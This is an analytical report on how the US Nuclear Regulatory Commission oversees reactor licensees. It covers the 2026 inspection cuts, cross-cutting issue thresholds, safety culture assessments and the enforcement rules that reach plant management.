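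| | From January 2024 | From September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Team inspection | Every 2 years, 250 hours (plus or minus 38) | Every 3 years, 64 to 81 hours per site |
| Team hours, averaged per year | About 125 | About 21 to 27 |
| In-depth follow-up of selected issues, per year | 4 to 8 cases; 74 hours (plus or minus 10) at a site with two reactors | 7 to 9 cases; 90 to 110 hours |
| Trend reviews, two a year | 20 hours (plus or minus 4) | 20 to 24 hours |

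The team inspection's hours, averaged over a year, have fallen by about four-fifths. The NRC has offset part of this by raising the minimum number of issues that inspectors follow up in depth each year from four to seven. The annual total for a two-reactor site falls by about a third, based on the midpoint of each range and the sum of the three rows of hours. Both versions also set aside 10 to 15% of the time in other routine inspections to check how the licensee handles problems.

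The change in scope may matter more for committees than the change in hours. Under the 2022 reporting guidance, the two-yearly team had to reach a conclusion on four subjects: the corrective action programme, the use of lessons from other plants, the licensee's audits and self-assessments, and whether staff felt free to raise concerns. The three-yearly team concentrates on the corrective action programme. The NRC has moved the other three to an appendix, and inspectors may choose them for an annual follow-up. Inspectors can therefore still interview staff about fear of retaliation, but these interviews are no longer a fixed part of the team's visit. The agency has also removed safety culture assessors from its examples of specialists who might join the team, and removed procedures on safety culture and employee concerns from the list of those the team might request in advance.

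The Commission explained its decision only in general terms. *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026), the memorandum that passed the decision to the NRC's staff, cited greater efficiency and effectiveness, as directed by the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law on advanced nuclear power. The Commission told the staff to keep the team inspection but with two fewer members and a narrower scope. It also said the agency was moving resources from oversight to licensing. The change is part of a wider revision that the NRC expected to reduce annual inspection hours by 37%.

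A fair argument for the change is that a visiting team spends much of its time learning what the resident inspectors, who work at the plant permanently, already know. Seven or more detailed follow-ups spread across each year could catch a stalled repair sooner than a large visit every second year. This seems plausible for equipment problems.

It is less convincing for the quality of review. Someone has to read many of a committee's decisions together to see that nobody ever objects, but inspectors who follow up seven separate issues may see only seven reasonable decisions. Earlier, when Kristine Svinicki chaired the NRC, Democratic politicians and environmental groups criticised a staff proposal to cut inspection requirements, Power Technology reported. The agency had defended the proposal as a way to concentrate on issues of greater safety significance.

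Herrera also recorded that the staff may adjust the inspection programme again if they observe a significant decline in safety performance. But the team inspection is one way the NRC would notice such a decline. The staff are also to assess the combined effect of this change and other regulatory changes, with a target date of December 2028. That is less than three years after the new interval began, so some plants may not yet have had a team inspection of the new kind by then.

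## How separate violations become a finding about management

In a year of inspections, the NRC can find a dozen small failures at one plant. For example, a technician skipped a calibration, an engineer took two months to evaluate a leaking valve, and a supervisor signed off a repair that nobody had tested. The licensee corrected each failure, and none hurt anyone. Together, though, they may mean that managers tolerate late and careless work, which would be more serious than any single failure.

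It is hard to judge fairly whether such failures together show weak management. Any large plant will have some in a year, and two inspectors could read the same dozen differently, one seeing poor supervision and the other bad luck. A licensee accused of weak management can reasonably ask which standard it fell short of. But if the regulator waits for a failure serious enough to settle the argument, that failure may be an accident.

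### Grades before 2000

The NRC used to rely mostly on judgement. In its systematic assessment of licensee performance, NRC managers periodically graded each plant in broad areas such as operations, maintenance and engineering. They could consider almost anything they knew, including how a plant's leaders reacted to bad news.

According to *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), an NRC staff paper for the agency's Commissioners, the NRC dropped the grades because the grading process had a reputation for being inconsistent, highly subjective and lacking transparency. In April 2000 the agency replaced that process with the Reactor Oversight Process, which ties the NRC's response to recorded failures and plant data.

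### Colours and the Action Matrix

The NRC's current rules for assessing power reactors are in *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), chapter 0305 of its inspection manual, reissued on May 14, 2026. They apply after an inspector has identified a preventable failure to meet a requirement or standard. The NRC calls the failure a finding only if it is more than minor, but the licensee must still correct minor violations.

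The NRC gives each finding a colour for its safety significance: Green for very low, White for low, Yellow for moderate and Red for high. Licensees also report performance indicators every quarter, and these get colours too. Each finding or indicator belongs to one of seven "cornerstones" of safety, such as keeping emergency equipment ready or preventing events that could lead to an accident.

The colours determine the plant's column in the Action Matrix, the NRC table that ties a plant's recorded performance to the regulator's response.

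| Column | What puts a plant there | What the NRC expects of the licensee | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing worse than Green, apart from White findings that the licensee identified itself | Correct the problems; find the cause of any White finding | Routine inspection; reviews the licensee's analysis of any White finding |
| 2 | Any other White finding or indicator | Find the cause of each, and any shared cause within a cornerstone | Extra inspection; a branch chief or division director meets the licensee |
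| 3 | One Yellow | Also find out whether weak safety culture contributed | Larger extra inspection, including its own check of how far the problem extends; the regional administrator holds a meeting, normally in public |
| 4 | Two or more Yellows, or one Red | Analyse the causes separately and together; carry out an improvement plan; explain it to the Commission, normally within six months | The most extensive extra inspection; a letter recording the licensee's commitments; considers an order |
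| 5 | The NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the licensee can or will operate safely | Stop operating and prepare for NRC decisions on restart | Orders a shutdown |

In columns 3 to 5 the NRC may also request or expect an outside assessment of safety culture. The chapter instructs NRC staff and does not bind licensees directly, so the third column of the table lists expectations rather than requirements. If a licensee ignores them, the NRC may widen its extra inspection. The plant also stays in its column until it satisfies that inspection, even if the equipment that failed has since worked properly for months.

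The NRC revised the entry criteria in May 2026. A licensee that discovers its own White problem now stays in column 1, so it has more reason to look for problems. Under the current criteria, a plant cannot reach column 3 on White findings alone, however many it has, or leave column 1 on Green findings alone.

The columns therefore measure how severe the worst recorded failures were, but give little information about how many smaller failures share a cause. Only the description of column 5 mentions management directly. One example it gives is a pattern of significant problems recurring because management controls failed to stop them. The NRC generally expects a plant to have been in column 4 before it moves to column 5.

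The agency's top staff official can approve a stricter or more lenient response than the one prescribed, but must inform the Commission and explain the decision in public. The official cannot move the plant to another column.

### Themes and cross-cutting issues

To identify patterns among smaller failures, the NRC tracks three "cross-cutting areas" across all findings: human performance, problem identification and resolution, and safety-conscious work environment. Inspectors label a finding with the area that helps to explain it. A technician's failure to follow a step in a procedure would normally come under human performance, and a repair that managers postponed too long would come under problem identification and resolution.

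Twice a year, the NRC counts the labelled findings at each site, once for January to December and once for July to June. A cross-cutting theme exists if a period contains at least:

- 20 findings in human performance, or
- 12 findings in problem identification and resolution.

The count is per site, so a plant with two reactors has the same threshold as a plant with one.

For the safety-conscious work environment, one event in 18 months can be enough to support a conclusion about management. The event may be a finding that affected more than one person, or serious enforcement action over discrimination against a worker. A "chilling effect letter", in which the NRC tells a licensee that staff may be afraid to raise concerns, also counts for as long as it remains open.

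When a theme first appears, the NRC records it in an assessment letter to the licensee and should review what the licensee has done about it. If the theme appears again in the next period, the NRC records it again and considers examining the corrective actions more closely. If it appears in a third consecutive period, the NRC normally opens a cross-cutting issue. In the letter that opens the issue, the NRC explains the basis for it, how the NRC will follow up and what would close it.

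An issue puts pressure on the licensee but creates no specific duty and does not change the plant's column in the Action Matrix. The NRC opens it to tell the licensee about its concern and to encourage action before something worse happens.

In the second consecutive letter with the same issue, the NRC may ask the licensee for a written response, a public answer or a separate meeting. It may also request a safety culture assessment. If the issue continues after the second letter and the NRC has exhausted these options, the head of the regional office or the director of the reactor office may meet the licensee's board.

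The NRC can close an issue more easily than it can open one. It can close an issue if the current period has fewer findings than the period in which it opened the issue, even if the number is still above the threshold, so a drop from 15 findings to 14 could be enough. It may also close the issue because findings have become less frequent in the past six months, or because its staff have confidence in the licensee's efforts. Relying on staff confidence brings back some of the judgement that the counts were supposed to replace, though the region must give its reasons in a letter.

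The counting periods overlap, so each finding about human performance or problem resolution counts in two of them. But the first and third periods share no findings, so an issue requires at least 24 findings about problem resolution, or 40 about human performance.

The NRC opens a cross-cutting issue for safety-conscious work environment only after the theme appears in four consecutive assessment periods, because fear of speaking up takes time to correct. A single event counts in exactly three periods, so one discrimination case cannot produce a cross-cutting issue by itself. There must also be another event or a chilling effect letter that remains open.

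### A plant that is slow to fix problems

Suppose managers at a plant start postponing repairs on January 1, 2027, and NRC inspectors notice immediately. Each quarterly report from then on contains three Green findings about problem resolution, while earlier reports had none. Nothing breaks badly enough for a White finding, and the thresholds stay the same. Letters are due nine weeks after the end of June and ten weeks after the end of December.

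| Period | Findings | Letter due by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 to June 2027 | 6 | None due | No theme |
| January to December 2027 | 12 | March 10, 2028 | First theme |
| July 2027 to June 2028 | 12 | September 1, 2028 | Second theme |
| January to December 2028 | 12 | March 11, 2029 | Cross-cutting issue |
| July 2028 to June 2029 | 12 | September 1, 2029 | The NRC may request a culture assessment |
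| January to December 2029 | 12 | March 11, 2030 | Senior NRC officials may meet the board |

The managers can postpone repairs for more than two years before the NRC opens a formal issue, and for more than three before senior officials might raise it with the board. The plant stays in column 1 throughout. If inspectors took six months to notice the delays, as real ones might, every date would be six months later.

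A worse plant would reach an open issue only slightly sooner. With six findings a quarter, the first letter would be due in September 2027 and the issue would open a year later, 20 months after the delays began. A slightly better plant might never reach that point. Eleven findings a year are too few for a theme, and if a plant has themes in the first two periods but only 11 findings in the third, its next theme counts as the first again.

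The NRC also has a quicker, informal route. Since October 2024, its guidance on quarterly reviews has covered potential safety culture concerns. Under this guidance, NRC managers should consider telling the licensee if findings with similar labels increase for more than one quarter or the resident inspectors raise a concern. At the invented plant, this could happen in the review due by August 18, 2027, nearly 19 months before the formal issue. A good licensee would probably act on such a conversation, but managers who are themselves the problem might wait for the letter.

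At the end of each year, the NRC also reviews the previous two years of findings for clusters in one programme, such as engineering or corrective action, and can direct later inspections there. Inspectors can therefore follow up a pattern despite the slow formal process, but that process delays the NRC from identifying the pattern publicly in a form that the licensee's board will recognise.

### Attention levels in the UK

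ONR relies more openly on judgement. It assigns each nuclear site one of three attention levels (routine, enhanced or significantly enhanced) and publishes the levels in its chief inspector's annual report. ONR can weigh a site's safety record, its hazards and the quality of its leadership together, and it does not need a set number of findings to raise the level.

At the invented plant, ONR could raise the level as soon as its inspectors agreed on what was wrong, possibly more than a year before the NRC's formal issue. But this decision is open to the same objections as the NRC's old grades. A site's managers may dispute the weight ONR gave to one bad inspection, and they have no threshold to point to. Outsiders may also misread the level, because it can reflect the site's hazards as well as its management. ONR has kept the old waste ponds and silos at Sellafield, in north-west England,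 at the highest level for years, largely because of what they contain.

The American system requires more judgement than the thresholds suggest, because someone has to decide whether each failure is more than minor and which label it gets. The number of Green findings used to vary noticeably between NRC regions, and the gap peaked in 2013. The NRC then trained its inspectors to apply the minor threshold more consistently. Between 2015 and 2020, findings that inspectors had to identify fell steeply, while those revealed by equipment failures fell much less. The pandemic also reduced inspections in 2020, but the NRC's staff attributed part of the drop to how inspectors interpreted the threshold. How close a licensee came to 12 findings therefore depended on its inspectors as well as its managers.

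### The 2025–2026 revision

In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the NRC to look for efficiencies in its inspections and listed the cross-cutting issues programme among the subjects to assess (NRC, *Improving Oversight and Inspection Programs*, 2025). In May 2025 the president also ordered the agency to reduce unnecessary burdens on licensees. That July, NRC inspectors began aiming for the minimum number of cases in each procedure instead of a typical number. The staff proposed much larger changes in February 2026, and the Commission approved them with some alterations on March 25.

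#### Inspection hours

The staff's plan would cut routine inspection at a typical two-reactor site by 38%, from 2,018 hours a year to 1,245. Reactor safety inspections would lose 30% of their hours, emergency preparedness inspections 56%, and the group that includes corrective-action inspections 49%.

The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, a March 2026 public fact sheet, repeats the 38% figure. The figure includes the 2025 changes and cuts to security inspections that were then only proposed. The NRC expected those cuts to halve security inspection hours.

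The Commission's changes make the final figure less certain. It kept the corrective-action team inspection, which the staff had wanted to abolish. Herrera also recorded that a new 175-hour engineering inspection would happen every three years, whereas the staff had proposed one every year. This reduces engineering inspection from an average of 280 hours a year to about 58.

#### What counts as minor

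Inspectors used to ask whether a failure had the "potential to lead to a more significant safety concern", a phrase the NRC never defined. Under the new approach, a failure is generally more than minor only if it had an actual impact. For example, a mistake that makes an emergency pump inoperable is more than minor, but one that reduces the pump's safety margin without putting its operation in doubt usually is not.

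This matters especially for slow correction. The NRC's *Summary of the Staff's Evaluation of the Proposed More-than-Minor (MTM) Screening Criteria* includes failure to perform a prompt evaluation among its examples of past Green findings with little or no safety impact. If the equipment kept working, a late evaluation that once would have added to the count may now be classed as minor, even though late evaluations are among the best early evidence that managers aren't dealing with known problems.

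As an exception, inspectors can, with agreement from headquarters, document an issue as a finding if it is new, involves a substantial loss of safety margin, or keeps recurring without effective correction. This would cover some of the worst cases of slow correction, but the staff expected to need it only rarely. Inspectors can also list notable corrective action documents in their reports so that later inspectors can follow them up. These entries are not enforcement actions, and the theme criteria do not include them.

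The NRC has since added the new screening to more of its inspection manual. *Change Notice 26-021* (2026) added it to the rules for inspection reports on May 8. In August, *Change Notice 26-035* (2026) changed how inspectors rate radiation protection failures, which affects the colours of findings as well as their number. A compromised ability to assess someone's dose, or a substantial potential for overexposure, used to be grounds for a finding worse than Green. Either one now shows only that a failure is more than minor.

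#### Broader labels

Inspectors used to label findings with a narrower "aspect" within a cross-cutting area. Since May 2026 the cross-cutting issues programme has used only the three broad areas, although the aspects can still help an inspector to choose between them. This leaves less to argue about, but it makes the number of findings a weaker guide to their causes. For example, twelve findings at one plant would make a theme even if their causes were unrelated, while eight that all came from poor evaluation of known faults would not, although they look like a management problem.

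### Fewer findings, same thresholds

Even before the revision, a theme about problem resolution required 12 findings in a year. Inspectors using the corrective-action procedure recorded 972 findings in ten years, more than under any other procedure, or roughly two a year for each US plant site. Other inspections can produce findings with the same label, so the two numbers are not directly comparable, but 12 in a year is clearly a lot.

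A simple model shows what happens if fewer failures qualify. Suppose that a plant would have had 16 findings about problem resolution in an average year under the old screening, and that they occur independently at a steady rate. The number in a year, $N$, then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of this kind, with mean $\lambda = 16$. The chance of a theme in one period is

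$$P(N \ge 12) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{11} \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!} \approx 0.87.$$

An issue requires a theme in three consecutive periods, and the chance of this in three given consecutive periods is about 71%. Suppose the new screening classifies half of these failures as minor, so that $\lambda = 8$, while the plant's managers remain as slow as before. The chance of a theme then falls to about 11% in one period and about 1% in three consecutive periods.

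The 50% reduction is hypothetical, and the NRC has not published a forecast for this kind of finding. A plant with 40 findings a year would still exceed the threshold after losing half of them. The plants most likely to fall below the threshold are those now somewhat above it, where an early warning would be most useful. Fewer inspection hours could reduce the count further. The NRC recorded 48% fewer security findings in 2025 than in 2024. A lapse in government funding had paused inspections for part of 2025, and the agency was also changing how it inspected.

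The NRC's staff anticipated this problem and told the Commissioners that fewer Green findings might affect cross-cutting issues. The NRC evaluation says that new theme thresholds "will be necessary", and the staff planned to work on these thresholds after the Commission decided on the screening. But the chapter the NRC issued seven weeks after that decision has thresholds of 20 and 12, and its revision history records no change to either number.

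Lower thresholds would fix part of the problem. In the model, a threshold of six would raise the chance of a theme in one period back to about 81%. To choose the thresholds well, the NRC would need to know how many findings the new screening removes in each area, and learning that will take at least a year of inspections. Until then, the informal quarterly review is a better safeguard than the count, provided that inspectors tell their managers about the minor failures they no longer document.

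### The NRC's case for the cuts

The NRC argues that US plants have become much safer while its inspection programme has stayed nearly the same size. Routine inspection took about 2,165 hours a year at each site in 2000 and still took 2,012 hours, on the staff's figures, before the revision. Over roughly the same period:

- the yearly number of accident precursors, events or conditions that meet the NRC's risk criteria for a possible step towards an accident, fell by about 60%;
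- unplanned reactor shutdowns since 2020 have averaged about half the rate of the first five years, despite a slight rise in 2023 and 2024;
- findings worse than Green averaged about 70% fewer a year after 2015 than in 2000–2014;
- performance indicators worse than Green fell by 86% on the same comparison.

The staff acknowledged that part of the fall in serious findings came from changed security thresholds. Much of the rest came from plant modifications that made each equipment failure less dangerous. Even so, the four measures support the same conclusion, and shutdowns in particular are a fairly unambiguous measure.

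There is also a reasonable case for the new screening. Under the old rules, a calculation error that had no effect on a pump and a mistake that disabled it could both be Green findings. The NRC argues that the remaining findings will mean more, that inspectors will reach more consistent results, and that licensees must still correct minor violations. Every plant also keeps at least two resident inspectors.

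According to the sign-off sheet for the staff's paper, the Region III office did not concur. The NRC has not released the text of a formal objection to the screening change. The staff's own list of drawbacks includes missing latent faults and taking longer to spot the early signs of declining performance.

Those drawbacks are directly relevant to the oversight of management. The improvement is a fleet-wide average, and the staff noted that the fall in accident precursors does not measure any one plant's performance. A plant can decline while the average improves, and postponed repairs may take years to lead to a shutdown or a Yellow finding. The plants also achieved their better record under the larger inspection programme, so the data cannot show how they will perform under the smaller one.

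## What safety culture assessments can and cannot show

A regulator can learn from a year of inspection findings what went wrong at a plant, but often not why managers tolerated it. In a safety culture assessment, people trained to study organisations question the staff, watch them at work and read their records. The NRC gives this evidence more weight than its own counts of findings. *Results of the Safety Culture Program Effectiveness Review* (McKenna, 2023) quotes NRC guidance that conclusions about a plant's culture should come from assessments by qualified staff, not from the labels inspectors put on findings.

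### How assessors work

The most detailed requirements are in the NRC's procedure 95003, *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 4 (Multiple/Repetitive Degraded Cornerstone) Inputs* (2022). NRC inspectors use it to judge assessments that licensees of column 4 plants have paid for.

Many assessments include a survey, in which staff say how far they agree with statements such as "my supervisor welcomes bad news". The NRC looks for a response rate of 80% if the assessors survey the whole site in person, and 60% to 70% for a survey by post or online.

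A safety culture survey can be misleading if the staff who don't respond have different views from those who do. Suppose that 65% of staff respond and 10% of them say they would hesitate to report a safety concern. If 30% of the non-respondents would also hesitate, the true figure is 17%. A site-wide average can also hide one bad department. If half of a 40-person maintenance crew is afraid to speak up, but only 5% of the other 760 staff are, the overall figure is about 7%, which looks healthy.

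The NRC checks the response rate of each group and asks what the assessors did about low rates. It expects an assessment to cover every level up to the company's senior managers, as well as contractors and support departments such as human resources. Inspectors disregard comparisons with other plants' scores unless the licensee supplies enough information to show that the comparison is fair.

Interviews and focus groups let staff explain their answers. In a marked-up draft of the NRC's procedure 93100, *Safety Culture/Safety-Conscious Work Environment Issue of Concern Followup* (2021), a focus group typically has 8 to 12 people from one work group, whom the inspectors pick at random from the organisation chart. One inspector leads the session, which lasts about an hour, and another takes notes. Individual interviews take about half an hour. The inspectors aim to hear from 10% to 20% of each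 work group.

A sample of this size is enough to detect a widespread problem but can easily miss a small one. Suppose that three people in a department of 60 have been threatened for reporting problems, and the inspectors pick ten people at random. The chance that they pick none of the three is

$$\frac{50 \times 49 \times 48}{60 \times 59 \times 58} \approx 0.57.$$

Even if one of the three is in the room, they may not want to talk about it in front of nine colleagues. The inspectors therefore have good reason to also interview the people who raised the original concern, their managers and the head of the employee concerns programme.

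Assessors also observe ordinary work, such as briefings before a job and meetings of committees that review corrective actions. In its 2025 guidance for its own assessments, the NRC assigns two assessors to observe the selected work in each area, so that the result doesn't rest on one person's impression. The assessors also read investigations of past problems and any culture assessments from the last five years.

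The assessors then sort this evidence by safety culture trait and check whether the methods agree. Suppose 85% of engineers say in the survey that managers fix the problems they report, but the corrective action records show repairs waiting for a year. The engineers may not know about the delays, or they may have stopped reporting problems they expect managers to ignore. Averaging the survey score and the repair times would be meaningless, so the assessors have to go back and ask the engineers.

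### Who does the assessment, and when

In a self-assessment, the licensee's assessors may work in the departments they are judging. In an independent assessment, as the NRC uses the term, they must come from outside those departments, and in a third-party assessment they must come from outside the licensee's organisation. The licensee usually still chooses and pays the third-party team, which limits the team's independence.

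| Situation | What the NRC looks for from the licensee | What the NRC does itself |
|---|---|---|
| Column 2 | An analysis of causes that considers the safety culture traits | Checks the analysis (procedure 95001) |
| Signs that staff are afraid to raise concerns | Depends on the case | May inspect, if the regional administrator approves (procedure 93100) |
| Column 3 | An analysis of whether weak culture contributed | Should evaluate the culture itself if the licensee overlooked a likely weakness (procedure 95002) |
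| Column 4 | A third-party assessment, normally less than 12 months old | Reviews it, then does an assessment of its own (procedure 95003) |

At most plants, a White finding does not lead to a safety culture assessment. Under procedure 95001, the NRC's *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 2 (Regulatory Response) Inputs* (2026), inspectors ask whether a weakness in safety culture could reasonably have been a main cause of the problem. If so, they check that the licensee considered this and wrote down its reasoning. They have 16 to 40 hours for the whole inspection if there is one White issue and 80 to 120 if there are two.

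In May 2026 the NRC added an instruction that inspectors should use procedure 93100 if they find that staff are reluctant to raise concerns (*Change Notice 26-022*, 2026). They need the regional administrator's approval to use it. A draft revision would extend the procedure from fear of speaking up to every safety culture trait, but in late August 2026 the NRC still listed the July 2021 version under its narrower title.

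In column 4, the NRC's assessors prefer to meet the third-party team before it starts, when a poor method can still be corrected. They generally stay out of its interviews and focus groups and read the notes afterwards, because people might answer differently with the regulator listening. If they judge the third party's work sound, they concentrate on how the licensee responded to it. If it missed a department, they run their own focus groups there, and if they have little confidence in any of it, they may do a full assessment. The NRC plans on 120 to 160 hours for reviewing the licensee's assessment and 80 to 360 hours for its own.

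### Survey scores and plant performance

Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), researchers at the NRC and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, ran the largest US test of whether safety culture surveys measure something real. They compared scores from a 2010 survey of 2,876 people at 63 nuclear sites, about 97% of those in the country, with measures of each site's performance. Sites with better scores tended to perform better in the same year. The researchers concluded only that culture may be related to later performance.

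The same-year correlation is decent evidence that survey scores aren't just noise, but it is weak support for using them as a warning. A bad year can make staff gloomy, so the correlation doesn't show which came first. Performance is measured per site, so the sample is only 63 sites. With a sample that size, a correlation needs to be about 0.25 to pass the usual 5% test for chance, and a correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation between sites. The survey also reached an average of 46 people per site, far too few to judge a single department.

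The blowout at Snorre A, a Norwegian oil platform, gives a reason to distrust good scores in particular. On November 28, 2004, gas escaped from a well and came up through the seabed beneath the platform. The crew regained control and nobody died, but a single spark could have destroyed the platform. *Safety Culture Assessment: A Mission Impossible?* (Antonsen, 2009) compared the investigations with a safety culture survey from before the blowout. The survey had given a favourable picture, but the investigators found that people had failed to follow procedures and had assessed the risks poorly, and that management had been too little involved in planning the work.

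The workers may have answered the survey honestly. If cutting corners is normal, the people who do it will probably say that they work safely, and a questionnaire is a poor way to find out that they are wrong. But Antonsen studied only one platform, and investigators who know that a well blew out will look for failings and find some. His comparison shows that a good score is compatible with serious weakness, but not how often the two occur together.

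### What the NRC's own data predict

In 2022 NRC staff reviewed the agency's safety culture programme, using data from 2007 to 2021. They tested whether the labels inspectors put on findings, such as "human performance", predicted trouble at plants that were still in column 1. The test relied on inspectors' judgements about behaviour and did not use a survey.

| Findings with the label in one year | Plants that left column 1 the next year |
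|---|---|
| Human performance: 14 or more | 42% |
| Human performance: fewer than 14 | 18% |
| Problem identification and resolution: 6 or more | 43% |
| Problem identification and resolution: fewer than 6 | 17% |

A plant with many such findings was more than twice as likely to get worse. The thresholds in the table mark roughly the worst tenth of plants, so out of 100 plants in column 1, about ten would have 14 or more human performance findings. About four of those ten would move to a higher column the next year, but so would about 16 of the other 90. A regulator that relied on this signal alone would miss about four-fifths of the declines, and more than half of its warnings would be false alarms.

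The result is also somewhat circular, because an inspector who already has doubts about a plant may look harder and record more findings of every kind, including the serious ones that move it to another column. It still suggests that the NRC's formal thresholds are too high. A plant with six findings about problem resolution in a year had a clearly raised risk, but a cross-cutting theme requires 12. McKenna reports that no plant had reached a cross-cutting issue in either area since the NRC raised the threshold in 2015.

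The team's evidence for full assessments is thinner. Five plants had been through an NRC culture assessment under procedure 95003 since 2006, and each time the assessors found weaknesses in several traits that had contributed to the decline. None of the five had returned to column 3 or 4 by the time of the review, which the team took as a sign that the process works. But five is very few, and two of them, Fort Calhoun and Pilgrim, closed permanently in 2016 and 2019. The plants also had thousands of hours of other inspection and large improvement programmes, so nobody can tell how much of the recovery was due to the assessment. Assessors who arrive after a plant has failed already know that something is wrong, so they haven't shown that they could have detected it beforehand.

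### The proposal to look earlier

The review team rated the NRC's culture oversight as highly effective in column 4, mostly effective in column 3 and only partially effective in columns 1 and 2, which means it was rated most effective at plants whose performance had already declined. The team recommended that the NRC allow its inspectors to evaluate the culture of a column 2 plant themselves when circumstances warrant it.

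The team based its main argument on a change to the Action Matrix. Until 2015, two White findings or indicators in the same cornerstone put a plant in column 3, where inspectors could make their own evaluation. The NRC then raised the threshold to three, apparently without considering how this would affect oversight of safety culture. One plant later had three White findings or indicators in four years, and then a Yellow one. The team thought an earlier culture assessment might have prevented some of this.

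Some NRC staff and managers disagreed. In their view, the Commission had decided that two White findings no longer justified the heavier response, which included culture evaluations. They also pointed out that column 2 inspectors already check for shared causes. The records of Duane Arnold and Point Beach give them some support. Both plants entered column 3 under the old rule in 2013, showed no significant culture weakness and have not gone beyond column 2 since.

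The best argument on the other side comes from two plants that entered column 3 after 2008. Inspectors read the licensees' analyses, judged that the licensees had identified the right culture weaknesses, and decided not to do an evaluation. Both plants were back in column 3 in 2010. By 2011 one was in column 4 and the other was under the NRC's special oversight for troubled plants that have shut down. A licensee's managers can evidently describe their own failings convincingly and still not fix them.

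The NRC has mostly not taken up the recommendation. The 2026 version of procedure 95001 lets inspectors look more closely when staff are afraid to raise concerns, but not when they find other weaknesses, such as poor decisions by managers. The gap that worried the team has also widened, because since May 2026 White findings alone cannot move a plant into column 3, however many it has.

The team also suggested routine culture assessments at every plant every two or three years, at an estimated 60 to 80 inspection hours per assessment. This would have needed the Commission's approval because the Commission had rejected the idea in 2004. Regional managers preferred the less time-consuming option of informal conversations with licensees after the NRC's quarterly reviews, and the NRC later adopted it.

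### Whether regulators should assess culture at all

People who favour assessments argue that culture shows in behaviour, such as whether a supervisor thanks or punishes the person who stops a job, and whether a committee changes a decision after an objection. An assessor can observe this behaviour months or years before a pump fails. The NRC's figures on labelled findings partly support this argument, and every review of a column 4 plant has found signs that someone could have acted on earlier.

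Critics reply that assessments come too late and are easy to prepare for. A survey records how staff felt on the day they answered, and at a column 4 plant the results may be up to a year old when inspectors arrive. Staff know in advance that assessors are coming, because the licensee has to tell them, and a manager who wants good scores can explain which answers reflect well on the department. Coaching staff for interviews and observation is harder than coaching them for a survey, but they can still behave better than usual for a week.

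The other objection is that a regulator that grades leadership will end up running the company. If the NRC says a plant's managers communicate badly, they will probably change how they communicate, whether or not the NRC is right, and the NRC then shares responsibility for the result. In 2004 the Commission declined to write a regulation on safety culture and told its staff not to survey licensees' employees, but to rely on inspectors' observations and more objective findings. The NRC still follows this policy. Its assessors may not run their own surveys, so when they distrust a licensee's survey, they check the results with interviews and focus groups.

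This objection seems strong against telling a company how to lead, but weaker against asking its technicians whether anyone answers their reports. Their answers bear directly on safety, and inspectors can check them against the records.

Cost is also in dispute. Benner, Collins and colleagues (2013), in *Reactor Oversight Process Independent Assessment*, found that nobody had rigorously compared the benefits of the NRC's culture oversight with its costs, and that NRC documents gave different purposes for it. The later review's figures on labels and declines filled part of this gap. The review didn't put a value on the declines that culture oversight had prevented, which its team said was impossible to measure.

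### Watching a board at work

The Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), has gone further than the NRC in observing senior leaders. After the 2008 financial crisis, it began to supervise behaviour and culture at banks, insurers and pension funds, and hired organisational psychologists to do it. They read board papers and minutes, interview directors and then sit in on board meetings, where they watch who speaks, who interrupts, how the chair treats a dissenting view and whether the board considers alternatives before it decides. DNB then discusses the patterns they find with the board and expects it to act on them.

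Observing meetings addresses a weakness of surveys, since a director may honestly believe that the board welcomes challenge while observers see every challenge cut short. It also suits safety committees, which make their decisions in meetings. But a board may behave better than usual when it is being observed, and two observers could interpret the same silence as fear or as agreement.

DNB described its approach in *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture* (2015), a book by its own supervisors and invited experts. The book mostly reports individual cases in which boards recognised a pattern and worked on it. These accounts are encouraging, but they come from the people who developed the method. A proper test would compare later losses or failures at the institutions DNB observed with those at similar institutions it didn't observe, and would need many years of data because banks rarely fail.

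### Use in an enforcement decision

A poor safety culture assessment is not in itself a violation. Only one safety culture trait, the environment for raising concerns, is tied to a specific legal requirement. That requirement, 10 CFR 50.7, forbids a licensee to discriminate against an employee for raising a safety concern. If an NRC inspector finds that engineers distrust their managers, the finding is important, but the inspector can't cite the licensee for it.

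An inspector can use the assessment to decide where to look. If a focus group in maintenance describes supervisors signing off untested repairs, the inspector can check the work orders, and an untested repair may well break a requirement. If staff in four departments describe the same pressure to skip steps, the assessment can also justify rejecting a licensee's explanation that a violation was one technician's mistake. An assessment can also help determine what a licensee should promise to change, or the licensee can promise to carry one out, as happened at the NIST reactor after the 2021 accident.

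A favourable assessment deserves less weight than an unfavourable one. After Snorre A, a regulator would find it hard to defend closing a case because of a good survey score without evidence from the work itself that people now find and fix problems sooner. When an assessment and the inspection record conflict, the record is usually the better guide to what people did, while the assessment may help explain why they did it.

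Assessments are least useful as evidence against individuals. Assessors promise not to attribute what people tell them, and few would speak freely without that promise, so a regulator cannot simply use a focus group remark against a named manager. Under the NRC's draft of procedure 93100, inspectors tell participants to contact them separately if they want the agency to act on a specific concern. The agency then handles the concern as an allegation, which has its own rules for protecting the person who made it.

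## Which enforcement actions reach management

The NRC's *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011) is not a binding rule, so an inspector who is sure that a plant's managers tolerate late repairs may still have no violation to cite. To make managers change, the regulator needs a violation, the licensee's consent, or grounds for saying that the existing rules no longer keep the plant safe enough.

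### Rules that an inspector can cite

The rule that best fits a licensee's slowness to correct problems is Criterion XVI of Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50, one of eighteen quality assurance criteria for power reactors. It requires licensees to identify and correct "conditions adverse to quality" promptly. For a significant condition, they must also report the cause and the corrective action to the appropriate levels of management. Failing to tell anyone above the maintenance supervisor about a serious fault is therefore a breach in itself.

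The NRC's *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Reactor Licensees*, a running list of its more serious cases, includes two from Browns Ferry, a Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) plant in Alabama. In May 2023 the NRC cited TVA under Criterion XVI because an uncorrected fault had disabled the high-pressure coolant injection system on unit 1. In November 2024 it cited TVA again because a degraded disc had disabled the equivalent system on unit 2. The two faults may be unrelated, but managers who took the first citation seriously would have looked for similar neglect on the other units, and an inspector can ask for evidence that they did.

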